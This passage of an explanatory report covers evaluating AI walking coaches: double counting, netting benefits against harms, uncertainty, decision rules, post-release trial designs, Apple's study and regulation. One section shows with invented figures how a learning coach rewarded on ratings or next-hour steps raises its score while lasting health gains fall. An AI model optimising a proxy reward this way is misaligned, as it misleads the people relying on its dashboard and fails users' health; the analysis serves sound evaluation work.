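If the model's link between steps and disease comes from studies in which active people ate as they liked, that link already reflects some of the extra eating in the last entry. Subtracting all of the extra eating would then count part of it twice.

An evaluator can combine the two methods by using measured QALYs for the first year and modeled QALYs after that, as long as they count each year's health only once.

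Benefits can overlap too. If a coach increases users' step counts and lowers their weight, both changes predict less diabetes, and adding the two predictions may count the same prevented cases twice. *Standards of Evidence for Conducting and Reporting Economic Evaluations in Prevention Science* suggests "trumping rules", which assign each later benefit to a single predictor. For example, an evaluator might use only weight to predict diabetes and only steps to predict heart disease. This usually gives a cautious estimate.

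Harms that tend to occur together can also be double counted. Moll, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *GLP-1 receptor agonists for weight reduction in people living with obesity*, halved the weights on nausea, vomiting and other gut symptoms because they may overlap. Adding monetary gains to QALYs can cause the same problem. *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* notes a dispute over whether QALYs already include the value of being well enough to work.

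### An invented account for 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people are offered a year's free use of a coach, and 7,000 of them use it. The users walk an average of 3,000 more steps a day than the 3,000 people who don't use it. In a randomized comparison, however, all 10,000 people together average only 300 more steps a day than the control group.

The evaluator's model counts one QALY for every 75,000 steps added to the group's daily total. The PACE-UP results imply a similar rate of about 85,000 steps per QALY. Comparing users with non-users gives 7,000 × 3,000 ÷ 75,000, or 280 QALYs. The randomized comparison gives 10,000 × 300 ÷ 75,000, or 40.

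| Entry | Basis | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain among users | Users compared with non-users | 280 |
| Selection bias | Difference from the randomized result | −240 |
| Gain from extra steps | Randomized comparison | 40 |
| Displaced care | 40 more late diagnoses, 0.2 QALYs each | −8 |
| Anxiety and burden | 600 more people affected, 0.02 QALYs each | −12 |
| Serious harm | 10 more people hurt, 0.5 QALYs each | −5 |
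| Net effect | | 15 |

Total steps don't capture the three harms, so the evaluator subtracts them. A direct measure of lifetime health would already include them, so if it showed a gain of 15 QALYs, subtracting the same 25 QALYs would count the harms twice and turn the gain into a loss of 10.

The net effect falls to zero if the loss from serious harm is 20 QALYs instead of 5, which would happen if 40 people were seriously hurt instead of 10. Even if no one in a trial of 300 people is seriously hurt, the true rate could still be as high as 100 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At 0.5 QALYs each, those 100 cases would mean a loss of 50 QALYs, more than the whole gain from walking.

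Harm can matter just as much in medical screening. *Modeling Test and Treatment Strategies for Presymptomatic Alzheimer Disease* describes 10,000 simulations, of which only 318 produced a net benefit. The most important factor was the harm from treatment, measured as its probability multiplied by its size.

### Why shared uncertainty matters

Suppose the gain of 40 QALYs has a standard error of 10, and the total harm of 25 has a standard error of 8. The uncertainty in the net effect also depends on whether the two errors are related. With $B$ for the benefit and $H$ for the harm,

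$$\text{Var}(B - H) = \text{Var}(B) + \text{Var}(H) - 2\,\text{Cov}(B, H)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if a higher benefit tends to come with more harm. This could happen if the evaluator doesn't know how long people will keep using the coach, because longer use would lead to more walking and more anxiety. The covariance is negative if the main uncertainty is about the quality of the advice, since better advice could lead to more walking and fewer injuries.

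| Relation between the errors | 95% interval for the net effect | Chance of a net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rise together (correlation 0.5) | −3 to 33 | 95% |
| Unrelated | −10 to 40 | 88% |
| Move in opposite directions (correlation −0.5) | −16 to 46 | 83% |

Subtracting the upper limit for harm from the lower limit for benefit gives a loss of about 20 QALYs here, which is too pessimistic in all three cases.

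If the trial measured benefits and harms in the same people, the evaluator can calculate each person's total and compare the group averages, which accounts for the covariance between benefits and harms. If the account is modeled, the evaluator can run thousands of simulations, each using one value for a shared input, such as length of use, to calculate both the benefit and the harm. *Joint distribution approaches to simultaneously quantifying benefit and risk* (Shaffer and Watterberg, 2006) recommends analyzing the two together in this way, but doing so hasn't been standard practice. Puhan and colleagues reviewed 16 methods for weighing medical benefits and harms and found that only four gave any estimate of the uncertainty in the combined figure.

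### One net figure or a table of outcomes

The best argument for combining benefits and harms into a single figure is that the evaluator has to state how much weight each outcome gets. Puhan and colleagues point out that without stated weights, nobody can check how a committee traded one outcome against another.

Tamoxifen, for example, helps prevent breast cancer but can cause strokes, blood clots and cancer of the womb. Researchers gave life-threatening events a weight of 1, severe events 0.5 and others zero. For 45-year-old women with a uterus and a 4% risk of invasive breast cancer over five years, the drug prevented a net 196 weighted events per 10,000 women. For Black women in their fifties with the same cancer risk, the weighted harms exceeded the benefits, which would be hard to see from a long list of separate risks.

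The best argument for a table is that a total hides who gains and who loses. In the invented account, the extra walking is worth an average of a day and a half of full health per person, while ten people each lose half a year. Some people would reject that trade even though the total is positive. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out a structured table and written reasons instead of a formula. The agency is likely to be less tolerant of serious risks in preventive medicines, because the people taking them may be healthy. Most users of a walking coach are in a similar position.

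The FDA also considers whether the people at risk of harm are the ones likely to benefit. The ten injured people might have accepted the risk if they were inactive and had the most to gain from walking, but if they were already fit, the coach exposed them to danger for little benefit. Sometimes the people harmed aren't users. The FDA counts the misuse of opioid painkillers by people other than the patient, and an evaluator of a coach might similarly need to count the harm to a user's partner who now eats dinner alone.

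Whether the benefits outweigh the harms can also depend on the user's goal. Moll and colleagues estimated that over two years, GLP-1 drugs would help 375 more people in every 1,000 lose at least 10% of their weight, but 110 more would have vomiting and 118 more would have constipation. The probability that the benefits outweighed the harms was 91% when the goal was to lose 10%, but 1% when it was to lose 5%.

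Much of that contrast comes from the weights. The researchers had no preference data for this group, so they used general values, giving a 10% loss a weight of 0.25 and a 5% loss a weight of 0.10. For people who worried less about side effects, even a 5% loss could be worthwhile. Someone who wants a coach to help them climb stairs may accept sore knees that would put off someone hoping to sleep better.

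An evaluator should publish the total with a table of each outcome in its natural units, such as steps, injuries and appointments, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Technology companies already use rules that combine benefits and harms. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the one at Spotify. The company releases a change only if all four of these conditions hold:

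- at least one outcome it hoped to improve has clearly improved
- every "guardrail" outcome has clearly stayed within a set margin of its old level
- no outcome has clearly got worse
- the experiment has passed its quality checks

In one example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening too much, which guards against music replacing podcasts. The podcast condition is a noninferiority test, like the one used to compare AI and human coaching for prediabetes, so finding no significant harm isn't enough to meet it.

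Each guardrail also gives a good product another chance to fail. If a harmless product faces ten independent guardrails and has an 80% chance of passing each, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To keep an 80% chance overall with one main outcome and three guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues' method requires about a 95% chance on each test. Reaching that level takes a larger trial, which is another reason to keep the list of harms short.

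A health agency could set two limits for the invented coach before seeing any results. The first is the smallest net gain that would justify the price. At $99 a person, a year's subscription for 10,000 people costs $990,000, so an agency willing to pay $100,000 per QALY would need a net gain of about 10 QALYs. The second is the most harm the agency would tolerate, whatever the net gain, which might be 20 extra people seriously hurt per 10,000.

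| 95% intervals | Decision |
|---|---|
| Net gain entirely above 10 QALYs and serious harm entirely below 20 people | Offer the coach |
| Net gain entirely below 10 QALYs or serious harm entirely above 20 people | Do not offer it |
| Anything else | Continue the randomized trial up to a maximum size set in advance |

If the errors in benefit and harm are unrelated, the interval for the net gain runs from −10 to 40 QALYs, so the agency would continue the trial. It might offer the coach now under the rule Moll and colleagues used, which counted a drug as beneficial if the probability of a net benefit was at least 60%. The coach's probability is 88%. This looser rule makes sense when waiting has serious drawbacks and mistakes are easy to reverse. An agency that chose between the rules after seeing the results could pick the one that supported the decision it preferred.

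Continuing the trial may not settle the matter. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 would be seriously hurt without the coach and the coach adds another 10. The trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out 20 or more extra cases per 10,000.

The agency therefore also needs a default in case the trial reaches its maximum size and the intervals still include both a worthwhile gain and an intolerable harm. For mostly healthy people, a reasonable default is not to offer the coach, because each person would lose an expected gain of about half a day in full health and could still walk for exercise without it.

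## Measuring after release, when the coach keeps changing

An agency that extends its trial by a year may find that the coach it was testing no longer exists, because a company can replace a coach's model or rewrite its prompts in an afternoon. Trials can take years. The one for the automated diabetes program that matched human coaches ran from 2021 to December 2024.

The users change too. Early users are often enthusiasts, while later ones may get the coach free with a watch. Even if the coach never changed, its net effect could shrink, because the free chatbots people would otherwise ask keep improving.

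### Which changes need a new evaluation

No company can run a year-long trial after every update. A sensible rule is to choose each check based on how the update could affect the advice or the people who follow it.

| Change | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| A clearer chart or a new button | Watch the usage logs |
| A new model or rewritten prompts | Repeat the safety tests of the advice, then randomize users between the old and new versions |
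| A new ability, such as unprompted messages or reading medical records | A randomized trial with and without it, including the harms it could cause |
| A new goal for the software to learn from | A randomized trial on total outcomes |
| A new group of users, such as pregnant women | A trial in that group |
| Much better free chatbots | A new comparison with people not offered the coach |

A company that builds its coach on another firm's model may not control when the most important change happens. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), a law firm's summary of a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, notes that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own. US regulators haven't settled what should prompt a recheck. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*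 lists this among the topics on which they invited comments in September 2025.

Comparing each version only with the last doesn't measure the coach's total effect. Ten updates that each add 20 steps a day in a two-week test may not add up to 200, because some of the gains could fade or overlap. If the first version had no effect on health, a version that improves on it slightly still has only a small effect. The company therefore also needs a comparison with people who don't have the coach.

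### Four designs for a live product

| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting holdout group | Effect of offering the coach, with all its updates, over months or years | People in the holdout find another coach or stop sharing data |
| Staggered release in random order | Effect of getting the coach earlier instead of later | The comparison ends when everyone has it |
| Random encouragement | Effect on people who use the coach because of the encouragement | Encouragement may change few people's use |
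| Randomizing each message | Effect of one message on the next hour or day | Later compensation can go unseen |

A holdout group, made up of randomly chosen users who do not receive the coach, comes closest to measuring its net effect. The group can be fairly small. If a company withholds the coach from 5,000 of 100,000 people, and daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000 as before, it can estimate the effect on steps to within about 85 a day. Measuring the effect on rare injuries requires far larger groups. The company has to measure steps the same way in both groups and add new people to each every year so that they keep resembling current customers. Paying customers may reasonably object to not receiving the coach, so a coach that comes free with a watch is easier to test.

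The result is an average over every version released during the period, so it can show that the coach helped people over two years but not which update was responsible.

In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets the coach, which makes the design easier to defend, but the order has to be random. Google released its coach first to owners of eligible Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices, and comparing them with people who got it later would bring back selection bias. If the model changed in May, people who started in March would have had two months of the old version and four of the new one by September, while people who started in May would have had only the new one. Differences between the groups would then combine the effect of how long people had the coach with the effect of the version.

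Random encouragement suits a product that anyone can already use, such as a general chatbot. Suppose the company invites a random half of 100,000 people to try health coaching, and the invitation raises use from 30% to 40%. If steps rise by 20 a day across the invited group, the complier effect, meaning the effect on people who use coaching only because they were invited, is 20 ÷ 0.1, or 200 steps a day. But dividing by 0.1 also makes the margin of error ten times larger, about 370 steps either way, so even a trial this large couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The invitation must also avoid promoting exercise, or it may get people walking whether or not they open the chatbot.

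Taking the coach away from existing users is a fifth option, but losing an established habit may not be the reverse of gaining it.

### What message-level trials miss

A trial that randomizes each message gets a lot of data from few people. With 300 users and a coin flip for each user every day, a 30-day month yields 9,000 randomized observations. This is a good way to learn whether a reminder works better at noon or at six.

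Suppose each message adds 300 steps that day but leaves the user tired enough to walk 200 fewer the next day. A coin flip each day decides whether to send a message. Half of the days with a message follow another message, and so do half of the days without one. Tiredness from the day before therefore lowers the average step count by 100 for both kinds of day, and cancels out when the two are compared. The trial finds a gain of 300 steps per message, although the true gain is 100 after subtracting the next day's loss.

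The evaluator can measure this offset by comparing Tuesdays that followed a Monday message with Tuesdays that didn't. Slower effects are much harder to detect. In Church and colleagues' exercise trial, the shortfall in weight loss began around week 10. By then, everyone in a message-level trial would have received roughly the same number of messages, so there would be almost no difference between people to compare. Keeping some people free of messages for the whole trial solves this, but it means adding a holdout group.

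Effects can also fade as people get used to the messages. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial, HeartSteps, in which prompts raised step counts immediately but the gains shrank over time. It also cites MyBehavior, an app whose users walked an extra ten minutes a day, with more lasting results.

### How a coach can raise its score without improving health

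Some coaches learn from people's responses which messages to send. One way to do this is with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option based on the situation, receives a score called a reward, and uses that score to make its next choice. What it learns to do depends on the reward. In this invented example, a coach chooses among three messages.

| Message | Average rating (1–5) | Extra steps in the next hour | Extra steps over two days |
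|---|---|---|---|
| "Great walk yesterday!" | 4.5 | 50 | 20 |
| "Take a brisk walk now" | 3.5 | 400 | 100 |
| "Ask a friend to walk tonight" | 3.0 | 100 | 300 |

At first the coach sends all three messages equally often, and the average rating is 3.7 and the average gain is 140 steps over two days. If ratings are the reward, it will learn to send only the praise, and its average rating will rise to 4.5 while the two-day gain falls to 20 steps. If steps in the next hour are the reward, it will learn to send only the second message, and its score will more than double while the two-day gain falls to 100 steps. In both cases the company's dashboard would show the coach improving. Average ratings can also rise because annoyed users stop giving them.

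Song and colleagues ran a 30-day trial of a bandit whose reward was people's ratings. Each day, participants answered a short survey about things like their confidence in exercising, then got one message meant to help them reach a daily step count. The messages were of four types: prompts to review recent activity, the benefits of exercise, the downsides of inactivity, and comparisons with other people. Each day the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five ways of producing the message, three of which used a large language model (LLM), GPT-4 Turbo.

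| Arm | Who chose the type | Who wrote the message | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit only | Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| LLM only | LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM with history | LLM, using the past 10 days | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit with LLM | Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |

People clearly preferred the LLM's messages to the templates, by about one point, though some of that may be due to length, since the templates were much shorter. The bandit added little. With templates, any improvement over random choice could be explained by luck. With the LLM, scores were about the same whether the bandit or the LLM made the choice.

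The bandit's formula may be partly responsible. It predicts the rating of message type $a$ as

$$\text{predicted rating}_a = x^\top \beta + \gamma_a$$

where $x$ holds the person's survey answers that day, $\beta$ is how much each answer matters, and $\gamma_a$ is how well people like that type of message. The bandit draws plausible values of $\beta$ and $\gamma_a$ from what it has learned so far, sends the type with the highest prediction, and updates its estimates after the rating arrives. But the first term is the same for all four types. The day's answers therefore can't change which type comes out on top, so this bandit could learn which type was most popular but not which type suited an anxious person on a bad day. With so few ratings, it may not have had time to learn even that.

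Song and colleagues report ratings and motivation but no step results, so their study doesn't show whether anyone walked more. They recommend measuring daily steps in future studies. Messages about the benefits of exercise got the highest ratings (3.74) and messages about the downsides of inactivity the lowest (2.93), so a bandit trained on ratings would tend to send more messages about benefits, though nobody knows which kind gets people to walk more.

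The results on motivation are weak. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively, and only 28 completed matching surveys at the start and end. They reported less guilt about not exercising, but also agreed more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the final survey fell in an exam month. Everyone had also received a mixture of the five arms, so the surveys couldn't have shown which arm changed motivation.

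### Apple's study of up to 200,000 people

In November 2026 Apple launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study with OpenEvidence, whose clinical AI tool is popular with doctors. Up to 200,000 US adults aged 21 and over can join if they have an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that runs Apple's AI features. Participants ask an app health questions and get answers with links to medical research. They can also share data such as activity, sleep, resting heart rate and lab results. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), they can rate the answers and complete occasional surveys. AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) describes the study as year-long.

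The study's aims are to learn what makes people trust the answers, whether they understand them, what they do about their health, and whether the app helps them prepare for a doctor's visit. It could be very informative about trust and understanding. Understanding was a serious problem in the Oxford trial, where people using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone.

As Apple describes it, though, the study can't show an effect on health, because the announcement mentions no comparison group. If changes in daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, data from 200,000 people would give the average change to within 13 steps, but wouldn't show how much of it was due to the app, the season or New Year's resolutions. Owners of recent iPhones who volunteer for a health study are also unlikely to be typical, and those who share their activity data may be more active than those who don't.

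Apple could fix much of this by having a random half of new participants wait three months for the app, while collecting activity data from everyone. With complete data, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 40 steps a day between the groups. Some people would ask another chatbot while they waited, so the study would measure what Apple's app adds to the tools people already have.

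### What regulators and payers ask for

None of the main rules requires a company to show a coach's net effect. In the United States, many coaches fall under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a January policy on low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not intend to check whether these products are medical devices or, if they are, whether they follow the device rules, including the rules for review before sale and for reporting harms. The policy states that being covered by it does not show that a product is safe or effective.

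A coach's maker can even mention a disease in its claims. For example, it may claim that the coach encourages exercise, and that an active life may lower the chance of high blood pressure. The FDA expects it to be generally accepted that the healthy habit reduces the risk, but the maker doesn't have to show that the coach gets anyone to exercise more. A claim to treat obesity would take the coach outside the policy.

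AI that counts as a medical device may face stricter rules. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after release. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Its decision may not apply to a coach that stays within the wellness policy.

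Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, comes closer to measuring health. Its 10-year ACCESS model pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes instead of the services delivered (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). In 2027, the model will expand to cover chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation, among other areas (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

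Paying for results is better than paying for app use, but outcomes can improve without the program. In the Alive-PD trial, more than two-thirds of the fall in average blood sugar also happened with usual care, so a payer that rewarded the whole fall would be paying mostly for improvement the program didn't cause. To pay for the net effect, the payer would have to subtract what similar patients achieve without the program and account for any injuries or displaced care. Many practices may struggle even to measure outcomes. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that many lack the measurement systems they need to succeed under outcome-based payment.

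In Britain, NICE's evidence standards for digital health products require less evidence for an app that encourages healthy habits than for one that diagnoses or treats disease, because the stakes are lower. The standards focus on the benefits a company claims, so a coach marketed as increasing walking could meet them without anyone measuring how much badminton the walking replaced. NICE's full appraisals include all health effects on patients, but a company can sell a coach directly to the public without one.

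### A minimum public report

Until a regulator or payer asks for more, companies could publish a short report each year. The example below is for an invented coach with a holdout group.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model A until June 9, then model B; prompts rewritten twice; the software learns from total weekly steps |
| Denominators | 20,000 people offered the coach and 20,000 held back; 11,000 opened it and 4,000 still used it after six months |
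| People lost | No step data at six months for 18% of those offered it and 15% of the holdout group |
| Total outcomes | 110 more steps a day per person offered it (95% interval 46 to 174), counting all movement |
| Harms | Injuries, delayed care and worsening anxiety in both groups, with how and when the company asked |
| Null results | No clear effect on weight, sleep or blood pressure; three message tests that found nothing |

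The denominators stop a company from reporting only on the 4,000 people who stayed. The dates let readers see whether the results apply to the coach they can buy now. Companies will probably be most reluctant to publish the null results, which readers need to judge the rest. If null results could go unpublished, a company could test a useless coach many times and announce only the few results that came out well by chance.
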